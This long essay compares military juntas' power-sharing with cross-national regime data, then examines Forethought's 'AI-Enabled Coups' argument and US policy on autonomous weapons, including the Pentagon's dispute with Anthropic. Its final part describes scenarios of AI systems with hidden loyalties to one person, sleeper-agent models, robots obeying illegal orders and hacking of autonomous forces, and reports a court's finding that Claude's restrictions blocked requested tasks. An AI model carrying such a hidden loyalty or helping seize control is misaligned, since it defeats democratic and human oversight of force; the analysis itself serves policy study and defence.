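Their partnership broke down over how to return to civilian rule. Outlook India's *Sudan’s Al-Burhan Vows To Retake All Territory From RSF* identifies the main obstacle as a plan to merge Hemedti's 100,000-strong force into the army, and the question of who would command the merged force. The army wanted to finish the merger in about two years, and the RSF wanted ten. Compromise was difficult for both sides because a merger would have given one general command of both forces and left the other relying on a promise. Fighting began in Khartoum on 15 April 2023, and each side accused the other of starting it.

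By late 2026 the war was in its fourth year, and neither side had won. The RSF announced its own government on 26 July 2025, and Hemedti was sworn in as its head on 30 August, according to The Rio Times' *Sudan Paramilitary Allies Demand Neutrality* (2026). In October the RSF captured El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur. allAfrica's *Sudan Timeline October-December 2025* reports warnings that the country was moving towards partition in practice. The army regained ground in 2026. The National's *Al Burhan's forces push towards RSF stronghold* (2026) describes an offensive that began in July and by 17 November had brought the army to within about 60 kilometres of Al Nuhud, a large RSF-held city in West Kordofan. An analyst at the conflict monitor Acled told the newspaper that defections by RSF commanders were weakening the force.

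The war has killed at least 59,000 people, driven about 14 million from their homes and brought famine to parts of the country. The UN human rights office verified 2,230 civilian deaths between January and October 2026 and attributed nearly 73 per cent of them to drone strikes. The UN has accused both sides of war crimes.

Diplomats had not stopped the fighting. The RSF publicly accepted a truce proposal in November 2025, but the army did not sign, and The Rio Times' *Sudan Army Claims New Gains in Kordofan* (2026) found no confirmed truce a year later. On 6 October 2026 Burhan again ruled out negotiations with the RSF, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), while Washington was pressing for a 90-day humanitarian pause. Deutschlandfunk's *Krieg* (2026) reported on 2 December that the United Arab Emirates had left the four-country group leading the mediation after failing to agree on a common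 position with the other members, the United States, Saudi Arabia and Egypt. Observers have repeatedly accused the Emirates of arming the RSF, which the Emirates deny.

### Handover dates, troops and removal

| Case | Who shared power | Rule | Who tried to break it | Outcome | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, 1962–63 | Joint chiefs' chairman and three service heads | Four co-presidents; election and handover within about a year | Pérez Godoy | Colleagues removed him and handed over on time | 1 year |
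| Ecuador, 1976–79 | Heads of three services | One council seat per service; navy presided | Nobody, as far as is known | Council handed over, later than planned | 3 years 7 months |
| Uruguay, 1973–85 | Senior officers, with a president beneath them | Officers chose and removed presidents | Bordaberry; possibly Álvarez | Officers removed the first and negotiated the end of the regime under the second | 11 years 8 months |
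| Guatemala, 1982 | Three army officers | Three-man junta | Ríos Montt | He dissolved the junta; his defence minister overthrew him 14 months later | 11 weeks |
| Greece, 1967–73 | Three army officers and their fellow plotters | Informal leadership by three men | Papadopoulos | He accumulated offices until Ioannidis overthrew him | 6 years 7 months |
| Peru, 1968–75 | Velasco and the three services | Services shared ministries | Velasco | He gained personal control until Morales Bermúdez replaced him | 6 years 11 months |
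| Sudan, 2019–23 | Army and RSF, with civilians until 2021 | Burhan as head, Hemedti as deputy, separate forces | Each side blames the other | Civil war | 4 years |

Each duration ends when the junta stopped sharing power, except for Greece and Velasco's Peru, where it ends when the leader who had escaped that arrangement fell.

The two Peruvian cases are the most similar pair, since the same three services staged both coups, about six years apart. One difference is that the first junta set a handover date within about a year and the second set none. When Torres Matos and Vargas Prada helped to remove Pérez Godoy, they replaced him with the army's commander, Lindley. In the coalition model this would have been dangerous, because Lindley could have turned on them next. But he was due to give up the presidency in less than five months, so he had little to gain from doing so and the risk to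 them was small. Under the second junta, anyone who helped the army replace Velasco before 1975 might have been choosing a ruler for many years.

The handover date also gave members of the 1962 junta something to disagree about. They had to decide whether APRA could run, and some people suspected Pérez Godoy of plotting with two candidates to stop Belaúnde from winning. A handover date can therefore make a leader easier to replace without reducing conflict within the group.

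Command of troops explains less well why Velasco lasted longer in Peru than Pérez Godoy. Pérez Godoy reached retirement around the start of 1963 and lost office about two months later. Velasco also retired from active service early in his presidency, in 1969, but governed for another six years. Pérez Godoy's title placed him only nominally above his three colleagues, one of whom commanded the army, while Velasco could appoint and dismiss ministers and used that power against his strongest critic in the navy.

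Ecuador and Guatemala both had three-man juntas, but their members had very different sources of support. Poveda, who presided over Ecuador's council, came from the navy, and if he had tried to rule alone he would have faced the much larger army under Durán Arcentales. Durán Arcentales could have used the army to take the presidency, but he would have had to remove two men with forces of their own. In Guatemala, the army was the only force that mattered. Ríos Montt did not personally control it at first, since he had been out of the service for about five years when the junior officers chose him. He needed only those officers' support, or at least their acceptance, to remove his two partners. The Guatemalan junta might have lasted longer if each member had led a separate service, though Peru's experience under Velasco shows that having a navy and an air force is not always enough.

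The cases of Uruguay and Greece suggest that the way officers remove a ruler affects whether they can go on sharing power. Neither country's president commanded troops himself, and both fell almost without violence. The Uruguayan officers had a recognised body that appointed and dismissed presidents, so they could remove Bordaberry in 1976 and go on governing together. The Greek officers had no body that could dismiss Papadopoulos, so removing him took a secret plot, and power went to its organiser, Ioannidis. He ruled from behind a figurehead president for eight months, until his coup in Cyprus provoked a Turkish invasion and the regime collapsed. Peru's commanders used soldiers to remove their president in 1963, but they had first agreed among themselves and with other senior commanders, and they too kept the junta together.

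The Sudanese case complicates the argument for a near handover date. Peru's commanders could return to their services in July 1963 with their forces intact. Sudan's planned return to civilian rule required the RSF's commander to give up his separate army, so he had more reason to fight as the deadline approached. The Argentine and Peruvian services also had separate commands, but a navy without a large land force cannot hold provinces for years against an army. The RSF could, because it had tens of thousands of fighters, its own businesses in gold and other trades, and probably foreign weapons.

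A junta that shares one army can usually settle a dispute over who leads it by finding out whom the senior commanders will obey. Burhan and Hemedti commanded separate forces, with no shared officers whose loyalty could settle the dispute for both. Burhan formally dismissed Hemedti as his deputy on 19 May 2023, five weeks into the war, but Hemedti kept his army and went on fighting.

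## Cross-national statistics on juntas and divided armed forces

Case histories can show how a junta kept or lost control of its leader, but judging how often each outcome occurs requires a list of dictatorships sorted by who held power. The best-known list, from Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) in *New Data Set*, covers 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. Each of its 4,587 entries describes one country in one year.

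A regime in this dataset is a set of rules, often unwritten, about which group supplies the leaders and who can influence them, so it can outlast several rulers. When one general overthrows another, the regime continues if his successor comes from the same inner circle, as Galtieri did when he replaced Viola. A new regime begins if a different group takes over, such as officers from another ethnic group in a country where ethnicity dominates politics.

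The dataset calls a regime military if other officers could constrain the ruler, dominant-party if a ruling party could, and personalist if one man controlled policy and appointments. A strongman in uniform therefore counts as personalist. *Military Rule*, by Geddes and colleagues, treats Brazil (1964–85) and Argentina (1976–83) as military regimes. Chile is harder to place, and researchers generally put Pinochet's regime in a mixed type, listed as "Military-Personal" by the Quality of Government Institute, a Swedish research centre that redistributes the dataset. This is a reasonable compromise between Barros and the historians who call the regime a personal dictatorship.

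### How long military regimes last

Military regimes are short-lived. About 13 per cent of them end each year, compared with about 2 per cent of monarchies. Between 16 and 20 per cent of their leaders lose power each year, depending on the source used for leaders' dates.

If the risk of ending stayed at 13 per cent every year, the average military regime would last 7.7 years. Argentina's lasted almost exactly that long, at 92 months. About one regime in ten would survive as long as Chile's and one in twenty as long as Brazil's. Real risks change over a regime's life, so these are only rough benchmarks, but they suggest that Argentina's regime lasted a typical length of time and the other two lasted unusually long.

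The types also differ in how they end. The table's percentages come from *Military Rule*. The first two rows cover regimes that collapsed, and the third covers elections held to end a dictatorship.

| | Military | Dominant-party | Personalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell to force | 43% | 64% | More than 90% |
| Gave way to democracy | Nearly 62% | Less than 45% | 36% |
| Outgoing rulers ran in the election | 19% | 83% | 78% |

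In this comparison, the military column includes the military-personalist hybrids, so Chile's junta would count alongside Argentina's.

Fear of what happens after losing office may explain part of the difference. About 69 per cent of personalist leaders were exiled, imprisoned or killed when they lost office, compared with 37 per cent of dominant-party leaders, and military rulers fell in between. A junta's other members usually have less to fear than its president, and they can go back to commanding their forces. If they can still overrule him, they can choose to give up power even when he would rather stay.

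These results depend heavily on the definition of military rule. A rival dataset by José Antonio Cheibub, Jennifer Gandhi and James Vreeland counts a dictatorship as military if the ruler is or once was a member of the armed forces. That definition yields 1,737 country-years of military rule between 1946 and 2008, whereas Geddes and her co-authors count only 575.

Wilson (2014), in *A Discreet Critique of Discrete Regime Type Data*, shows how the choice of definition changes the coding of Nicaragua, which the Somoza family ruled until 1979. Cheibub's group codes the father as a military ruler, the elder son as a civilian because he had no military career, and the younger son as military again. Geddes codes one personalist regime throughout, which is more useful for studying power-sharing because the family kept control of the country between 1956 and 1967. Neither definition is wrong, but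 a researcher who uses the first dataset to test an idea about juntas is mostly studying rulers who did not answer to one.

### Why length is a poor measure of sharing

In 1963, Peru's commanders removed a co-president who was acting as sole ruler, held the promised election and left office on the promised day. In a table of regime lengths, their junta appears as a regime that failed after one year. A strongman who shut out his colleagues and governed for twenty years would look far more successful. Using duration to judge whether officers shared power therefore misclassifies some of the clearest cases.

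The first problem is the choice of regimes. Geddes limited her original sample, published in 1999, to regimes that lasted at least three years. This cutoff excludes the Peruvian junta, which kept its bargain. It also excludes juntas like Guatemala's of 1982, which broke up after eleven weeks, unless the researcher counts the strongman's rule that followed as part of the same regime. The later dataset includes shorter regimes but still does not record whether anyone obeyed the rules.

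Figures on leaders have a similar flaw. Médici handed over Brazil's presidency on time in 1974, as the officers' bargain required, but a simple count of leaders losing office would count his exit the same way as the overthrow of Pérez Godoy. Researchers using Svolik's data on leaders can leave out rulers with term limits, and Geddes and her co-authors report results with and without them. Leaving these rulers out avoids mistaking an orderly handover for a failure, but it also removes the regimes that best test term limits.

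A single label for a whole regime also hides changes within it. Wilson chose Brazil as a case because its Institutional Acts changed the regime so much, but none of the three datasets he examined records those changes. Brazil has the same label before and after the Fifth Act, for example.

Longer-lasting military regimes may even have shared power less. According to *Military Rule*, about 60 per cent of dictators who seized power by armed force later created a civilian party or allied themselves with an existing one. Regimes in which a military ruler created a party lasted three times as long, on average, as those in which he had none. But having his own party is also a common sign that a ruler is gathering power, because it frees him from depending on other officers. Some long-lived military dictatorships probably survived because other officers could no longer constrain their leader.

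### How the personalism index works

A yearly measure of the leader's power avoids some of these problems, because a general can score low in his first year and high in his tenth. *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, uses data on about 200 regimes to study how some dictators concentrate power at the expense of their allies. They published the data on the *Autocratic Regime Data Set* site, which describes the data as an extension of the earlier dataset with characteristics that can change over a regime's life.

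Coders answer yes-or-no questions about particular facts, such as whether the leader personally controls the security service, rather than rating how personal a regime feels. The answers form the eight signs that Escribà-Folch and Timoneda also use. A statistical model called an item response model then combines the answers into one score, estimating how well each sign separates more personal regimes from less personal ones. Psychologists developed such models for exams, in which some questions separate strong students from weak ones better than others do.

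In its usual form, the chance that sign *j* is present in a given year is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the leader's level of personal power, which nobody can observe directly. The number *b* is the level of power at which the sign has a 50% chance of appearing, and *a* measures how sharply that chance rises as power grows.

Suppose, for illustration, that control of the secret police has *a* = 2 and *b* = 0. A leader with θ = 1 would then control the secret police 88 per cent of the time, and one with θ = −1 would do so 12 per cent of the time. If founding a party had *a* = 0.5 and the same *b*, the figures would be 62 and 38 per cent. Seeing that a leader controls the secret police should therefore change the estimate of his power much more than seeing that he has founded a party. The model finds the most likely θ given all eight answers, and the results are put on a scale from 0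 to 1.

Such an index is much better suited to studying juntas than a single label, but it measures the leader's means of control and not the limits on him. Pinochet's control of army promotions and the secret police should give him high scores on the questions about armed force. But none of the eight questions covers whether he could pass a law without the navy's signature, and the index would not record his colleagues' refusal to give him emergency powers in 1988. It would also count his never founding a party as a sign of weaker personal rule, although he may not have needed one.

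The coders also depend on histories written afterward. Historians of Chile disagree about how far Pinochet controlled the junta, but a coder has to answer each question yes or no. If a book describes someone as a strongman, the coder may be more likely to conclude that he controlled the security service too. This could make the eight signs seem more correlated than they were.

### Does a divided group help its leader?

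A leader who wants more power needs his colleagues not to block the steps he takes to get it. "Power Concentration," a chapter in *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2018), links his chances of success to divisions in the group that seized power with him. United colleagues can bargain with him as a bloc and credibly threaten to remove him. If they are already split, he can offer one faction what he takes from another.

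A president also gains less from sharing power with a commander who cannot guarantee how rival factions in his own service will act. He therefore has more reason to seek protection elsewhere, such as from a party. For these reasons, Geddes and her co-authors expect more strongmen to emerge where armed forces are divided, which seems to contradict the idea that Argentina's rival services kept one another in check.

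The contradiction is smaller than it looks because "division" can mean two things. Argentina's navy constantly disagreed with the army, but it had its own chain of command, so an admiral who voted against a general could expect his ships to obey him. Guatemala's 1982 junta was also divided, but its three army officers had no separate forces with which to resist one another. Most of the damage to power-sharing probably comes from divisions like Guatemala's, and a single measure of factionalism could easily mix up the two kinds.

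Unity is also hard to measure before a leader has begun to exploit divisions. When a general wins by playing his colleagues off against each other, quarrels they could have settled become famous, and historians then describe the group as factionalized from the start. Even a group with no serious disagreements can lose control of its leader if each member waits for someone else to risk confronting him, and waiting is more tempting in a larger group.

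### Do juntas start more wars?

In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Weeks (2012) argues that whether sharing power makes a government more careful about using force depends on who has to agree. She sorts dictatorships into four types by whether insiders can punish the leader for a bad decision and whether those insiders are soldiers or civilians.

| | Civilian | Military |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders can punish the leader | Machine | Junta |
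| Nobody can restrain the leader | Boss | Strongman |

*Jessica Weeks*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison interview about her research, includes Saddam Hussein and Mao among its examples of unchecked leaders. A "machine" is usually a party regime whose senior figures can hold the leader to account.

Weeks combined parts of Geddes's coding with other variables and used the resulting measure to compare how often governments started conflicts in the second half of the twentieth century. Strongmen started them most often, followed by juntas and bosses, and then by machines and democracies. Regimes in which officers shared power therefore started fewer conflicts than those ruled by one officer, but more than civilian regimes with a similar degree of power-sharing.

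Weeks's explanation is that officers are less sceptical about using force than civilian insiders are. A junta can stop a president from acting alone, but it will not restrain him much if the other members think an attack is a good idea. Her 2014 book, *Dictators at War and Peace*, includes Argentina's junta as a case. The Falklands War fits her explanation because the navy wanted the operation. But the war began under Galtieri, when power in Argentina was less divided than it had been for years, a fact that calling the 1982 government a "junta" conceals.

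Weeks studies militarized interstate disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. *Military Rule* summarises her finding as one about war, but a pattern in these disputes might not hold for full-scale wars, which are much rarer and so harder to study statistically.

Another possibility is that dangerous surroundings produce both juntas and disputes. A country with a hostile neighbour tends to keep a large army, which makes it easier for officers to seize power. Argentina and Chile were both ruled by juntas when they nearly went to war in 1978, but their border dispute predated both regimes. Attributing that year's military moves entirely to junta rule would overlook the part geography played.

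Brian Lai and Dan Slater offered a different account in 2006. They found that governments led by military men started more conflicts than party-based ones, and argued that officers with a weak hold on power attack abroad to win support at home. They found no difference between military executives who shared formal powers with civilians and those who did not. Geddes and her co-authors take this to mean that civilians with a formal right to restrain a military partner cannot do so in practice. Weeks's result suggests that fellow officers sometimes can. This is probably because officers command troops and civilians do not, although the two studies also classified regimes differently.

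Hanne Fjelde found in 2010 that civil war was more likely to begin under military regimes than under dominant-party regimes, perhaps because parties are better at drawing opponents in. When Wilson extended her analysis, the predictions changed with the choice of dataset, and a few unusual cases affected the results. The finding may still be correct, but it is a poor basis for a precise estimate of how much a junta raises the risk of civil war.

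### Armed forces outside the army

Some rulers divide armed force instead of votes, usually by building up a presidential guard, militarized police force or militia beside the regular army. Erica De Bruin, an American political scientist, has done the most thorough statistical research on whether such counterbalancing works. For her 2020 book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, she compiled data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. She drew on more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news reports and other sources, according to *6+1 Questions*, an interview with her in Duck of Minerva. For each force she recorded who supervised it, how it was staffed and equipped, and where it was deployed, since a militia without weapons or stationed far from the capital is unlikely to stop a coup.

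De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, combined such data with sixteen case studies and found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed where rulers had counterweights. She tested whether having more forces made it harder for plotters to organise across them or gave some soldiers a reason to fight back, and found more support for the second explanation. Members of a presidential guard expect to lose their jobs and privileges if the army wins, so they are less likely to stay in their barracks and wait to see who wins.

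Counterbalancing does not seem to stop officers from attempting coups. De Bruin argues in the book that regular soldiers resent rival forces, and that this resentment can provoke a coup attempt. A ruler who creates a guard may therefore face an attempt he would otherwise have avoided, but he is more likely to survive it.

Resistance can also prolong the fighting. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* summarises Erica De Bruin's finding that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but that an armed counterweight makes escalation more likely. The war between Sudan's army and the RSF is an extreme example of two forces that could each refuse to give way. Sudan also shows that a counterweight does not always protect a ruler, since the RSF did not save Bashir.

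The book compares four governments that created new counterweights. Coups removed Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana in 1966 and Modibo Keïta in Mali in 1968, while Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba survived. The review suggests that the type of force helps explain the difference. Four cases are too few to show which type is safest, especially since Castro led a victorious revolutionary army and Nkrumah inherited a colonial one.

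Counterbalancing can both help and hurt a junta, because De Bruin studies how rulers stay in power, while a junta's members may need to remove their president. In the simple calculation based on Svolik's argument, a presidential guard that halved the chance of a successful coup would cut the risk to a leader who grabs power from 0.25 to 0.125, well below the 0.2 needed to deter him. The same guard would raise his score on the personalism index. Whether dividing armed force protects shared rule therefore depends on who commands the second force, since a guard that answers to the president protects only him.

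Navies and air forces have their own commanders and political interests, but they belong to the regular military, so De Bruin's results on forces outside it apply to them only by analogy. Chile's Carabineros are closer to the forces she studied. They reportedly obstructed Pinochet's plan on the night of the 1988 plebiscite, and their commander could risk this because he held a junta seat and did not owe his position to Pinochet alone.

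### Weak leaders and strong rules

All four lines of research share the problem of reverse causation. Rules may appear to keep leaders weak when weak leaders are the ones who accept rules. Viola, for example, had no seat on Argentina's junta, which soon dismissed him as president. But he already had little support in the army when he took office, so he was too weak to ask for better terms. His dismissal therefore doesn't show that keeping the president off the junta prevented a strongman.

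An invented example of 100 juntas shows how misleading the pattern could be. Half have a strong leader and half have a weak one. Strong leaders become strongmen 80 per cent of the time and weak leaders 20 per cent, whatever rules they have signed. A fifth of the strong leaders accept power-sharing rules, compared with four-fifths of the weak ones.

| | Juntas | Strongmen | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
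| With sharing rules | 50 | 16 | 32% |
| Without sharing rules | 50 | 34 | 68% |

The rules seem to cut the risk by more than half, although by construction they do nothing.

Comparisons between countries can also err in the opposite direction, by making useful rules look ineffective. Leigh and Merino insisted on unanimity in 1974 because Pinochet was already trying to dominate them. If officers adopt their strictest rules when they most fear a colleague, strict rules will often appear alongside ambitious leaders.

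Studies of counterbalancing have the same difficulty. Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster, in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer Group Effects*, found that between 1976 and 2005 rulers copied the practice from countries with a similar history of coups. Rulers therefore don't create guards and militias at random, and some of the coups that follow would have happened anyway. De Bruin reduces the problem by looking at when rulers create new forces, but a ruler might still create a guard because he has heard of a plot.

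Statistical controls help only if researchers can measure how strong a leader was before the officers agreed on the rules. Data on troop numbers and rank are available for many countries, but data on a general's personal following usually are not. Researchers could take a more direct approach by listing each power-sharing rule and each occasion on which a leader had both a motive and the means to break it, then recording what he did. The records would include two suspensions of the fourth-man rule in Argentina, and one extended presidency and several on-time handovers in Brazil. Collecting them for dozens of juntas would take years of archival work, and many juntas never wrote their rules down. The existing regime data also end in 2010, before officers took power in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger in the 2020s.

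## Proposals and present practice for dividing control of military AI

Every coup in these datasets needed people to carry it out, and some of those people could have refused. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in established democracies. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. De Bruin, who found that coups succeed less often where rulers keep rival armed forces, commented on the paper.

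### How AI could replace the people who might refuse

The argument depends on AI systems far beyond today's, which would outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and would control robots that could fully replace soldiers. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought such systems plausible within five or ten years.

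In the simplest case, a head of state has military robots that follow his orders over anyone else's. Forethought calls this a singular loyalty, and it could arise without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, officials buy robots in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority if the two conflict, so in some circumstances the robots would carry out illegal orders. A leader who had not considered a coup when the robots arrived might consider it later.

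An AI system could also be secretly loyal to one person. The chief executive of an AI company might replace his engineers with AI systems that obey him, and order those systems to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next model. That model could help build the one after it. Eventually the army might buy weapons that pass every test but obey him.

Exclusive access is dangerous even if the armed forces use no AI. A few executives or officials with far better models than everyone else could secretly design and manufacture their own weapons. If the army had autonomous weapons, they could try to hack those instead. Either way, they would not need to control the whole military, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

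Nobody has tested this argument as a whole, and it is hard to see how anyone could. It rests on scenarios, reasoning about incentives, and comparison with the more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Researchers have tested only one step experimentally, by training "sleeper agent" models that hide a goal until they can act on it. But Forethought accepts that current models' deception is basic and easy to discover, and that secretly building a loyalty into a prominent model would be very difficult at present.

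The history is good evidence that plotters have needed cooperation and have sometimes failed to get it. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if plotters no longer needed cooperation, because there are no such cases. A scenario can show that a chain of events is possible, but each extra step makes the whole chain less likely. Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high" but gives no probability in the main text.

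### What Forethought proposes

| Proposal | What it is meant to stop | A way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Buy military AI from several independent developers | One developer hiding a loyalty in most of the force | Different manufacturers might all use one developer's AI |
| Let no single person direct enough systems to stage a coup | A leader ordering the machines to seize power | The leader might appoint everyone who shares control |
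| Give several bodies access to the same capabilities | A small group out-planning or out-hacking everyone else | More people could leak or misuse them |
| Audit models for hidden loyalties | Secretly loyal systems reaching the army and government | The developer might have better AI than the auditors |
| Train systems to obey the law | A leader using obedient machines for illegal acts | The law might be unclear in a constitutional crisis |

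Forethought describes two ways to divide command. In one, junior officers each control a small group of autonomous weapons, so a general who wants to use many of them must go through human subordinates. In the other, a large group of weapons acts together, but several people must approve its orders. A major change of objective would need more approvals than a minor one, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

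Access to AI would depend on the capability. Few people would be able to use AI for military research, and several government bodies would oversee that use. Those who protect critical systems would get hacking tools before anyone else. Strategic advice would be widely available, so that no politician had a much better adviser than his opponents.

Auditors would need to see a model's internal workings, its training data and the history of changes to its code. Developers would store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that anyone could later check whether someone had altered the model. Forethought more tentatively suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, and having a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement.

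The proposal for several suppliers doesn't fit easily with the point about a few battalions. If three companies each supplied a third of an autonomous army, a hidden loyalty in one company's machines would still give a plotter far more than a few battalions. The other companies' machines would help only if someone could order them to resist and did so in time.

Forethought also concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but replies that he could not remove all of them without help, and that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. The second reply seems stronger, since a safeguard that a determined plotter could defeat might still deter an opportunist.

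### Whether better hacking changes the risk

Taking over an army's machines by hacking requires a large advantage over its defenders and an army with enough autonomous weapons to be worth taking over. Such an advantage began to look more realistic in 2026, when Anthropic, a US AI company, decided that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks and find and exploit software flaws by itself.

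Some people who work on AI governance concluded that a plot would need fewer participants, and that plotters might not need to capture weapons, since they could disable important networks at the height of a political crisis and then use conventional methods. Anthropic responded by giving selected companies, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, access to the model so that they could repair their systems first. This is close to what Forethought had recommended, but it left a private company to decide who counted as a defender.

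These developments are stronger evidence for the risk of disruption than for the risk of a robot coup. Finding flaws in commercial software falls far short of controlling many separate military systems at once, and no country is known to have replaced most of its soldiers with autonomous weapons. Anthropic's lead may also be brief. If competitors develop similar models, no single group will have exclusive access, but more groups will be able to attack.

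### Who may authorise autonomous weapons in the United States

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's January 2023 directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

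The deputy secretary can waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a defence news site, that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review, and the site later found it unclear whether any ever had. This makes it hard to tell how strong a check the review is.

The review also covers only whether a type of weapon is safe and lawful enough to use, not how many of them one person may command, which is the problem Forethought addresses. A drone could pass both reviews and still belong to a force under one person's command.

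Congress has some oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the secretary must tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. He must also report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In a letter a week later, Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth, the defence secretary, about any revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

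Much depends on what the new version counts as a weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points to a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and favours updating the existing definitions. CSIS, a Washington research institute, wants the definition to include the software that connects sensors, decisions and weapons. This would matter for dividing control because whoever runs that software could direct many weapons that look harmless when officials review them one at a time. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Senate defence bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law and make the Pentagon report incidents, but the bill gives little detail about the human judgement it calls for.

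### The Pentagon's suppliers and its dispute with Anthropic

In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, but at the time only Anthropic supplied advanced AI for its most secret work. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model approved for classified networks, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect*. The German broadcaster DW reported that no other AI company had clearance for confidential military use before the dispute began.

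Anthropic's contract excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic kept its two exceptions during talks about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. In late February, according to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, Hegseth threatened to either use emergency production powers against the company or declare it a supply-chain risk. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered the supply-chain risk designation, which no American company had received before.

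The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached conflicting results. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled on 27 August that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism (Fortune, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other statute.

MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority upheld the designation because Claude's built-in restrictions had already stopped it from performing tasks that government users requested, and because they thought it reasonable to worry that a defence system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company that openly builds safety limits into its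 products.

The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and defence contract work. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider in October, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number to base a prediction on. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon might not return to Claude, because the California ruling does not oblige it to. MeriTalk reports that officials said they had completed about two-thirds of the move to other systems by June.

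The dispute counts against Forethought's hope that contract terms would be hard to remove because a government cannot change them alone. The Pentagon could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could find another supplier. OpenAI took over the deal, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic calls Pentagon's supply chain risk label illegal*. Competition between suppliers can protect a government from one company's hidden loyalty, but it also makes any one company's refusal less effective.

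Forethought's reasoning also gives the Pentagon's position some support. In *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label*, Thubron quotes an official who objected to a vendor inserting "itself into the chain of command". Forethought considers AI company executives the likeliest source of secret loyalties, and a company that can train disclosed limits into a model might also be able to train in hidden ones. Anthropic's limits were not secret, since it had written them into the contract, but the department still had to trust the company about how the model would behave in combat.

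NSPM-11 tries to reduce that dependence. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), it gives instructions to use commercial and open-source AI from diverse suppliers, and to write contracts that stop vendors from disabling critical systems without federal approval. Such contracts would prevent a company from coercing the armed forces by threatening to switch its systems off, but would also prevent it from switching them off during a coup led from inside the government.

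### Several suppliers and several commanders

Suppose the Pentagon bought autonomous weapons from four unconnected companies and gave one general control of them all. A hidden loyalty in one company's products would affect only a quarter of the force, but the general could order every machine to seize the capital. If four generals instead commanded weapons from a single company, they could resist one another, but a hidden loyalty or software flaw could affect all four forces at once. Supplier diversity and divided command therefore address different threats.

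A commander is independent only if he can refuse an order and keep control of his forces afterwards. Control of soldiers depends partly on whom they choose to obey, but control of autonomous weapons might depend on who holds the codes that authenticate orders. If a president could dismiss an officer and transfer his codes within an hour, the officer's refusal would delay a coup by at most that long.

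The United States has a single chain of command from the president through the defence secretary, so none of its commanders is independent in this sense. Control may soon become more centralised. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo setting out a plan to bring scattered drone efforts together by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon intends to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

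Vincent writes that the new command needs authorisation in law. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create it under an existing statute and notify Congress within 60 days. The second account seems more likely to be right, given that Trump re-established Space Command in 2019. The Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require legislation.

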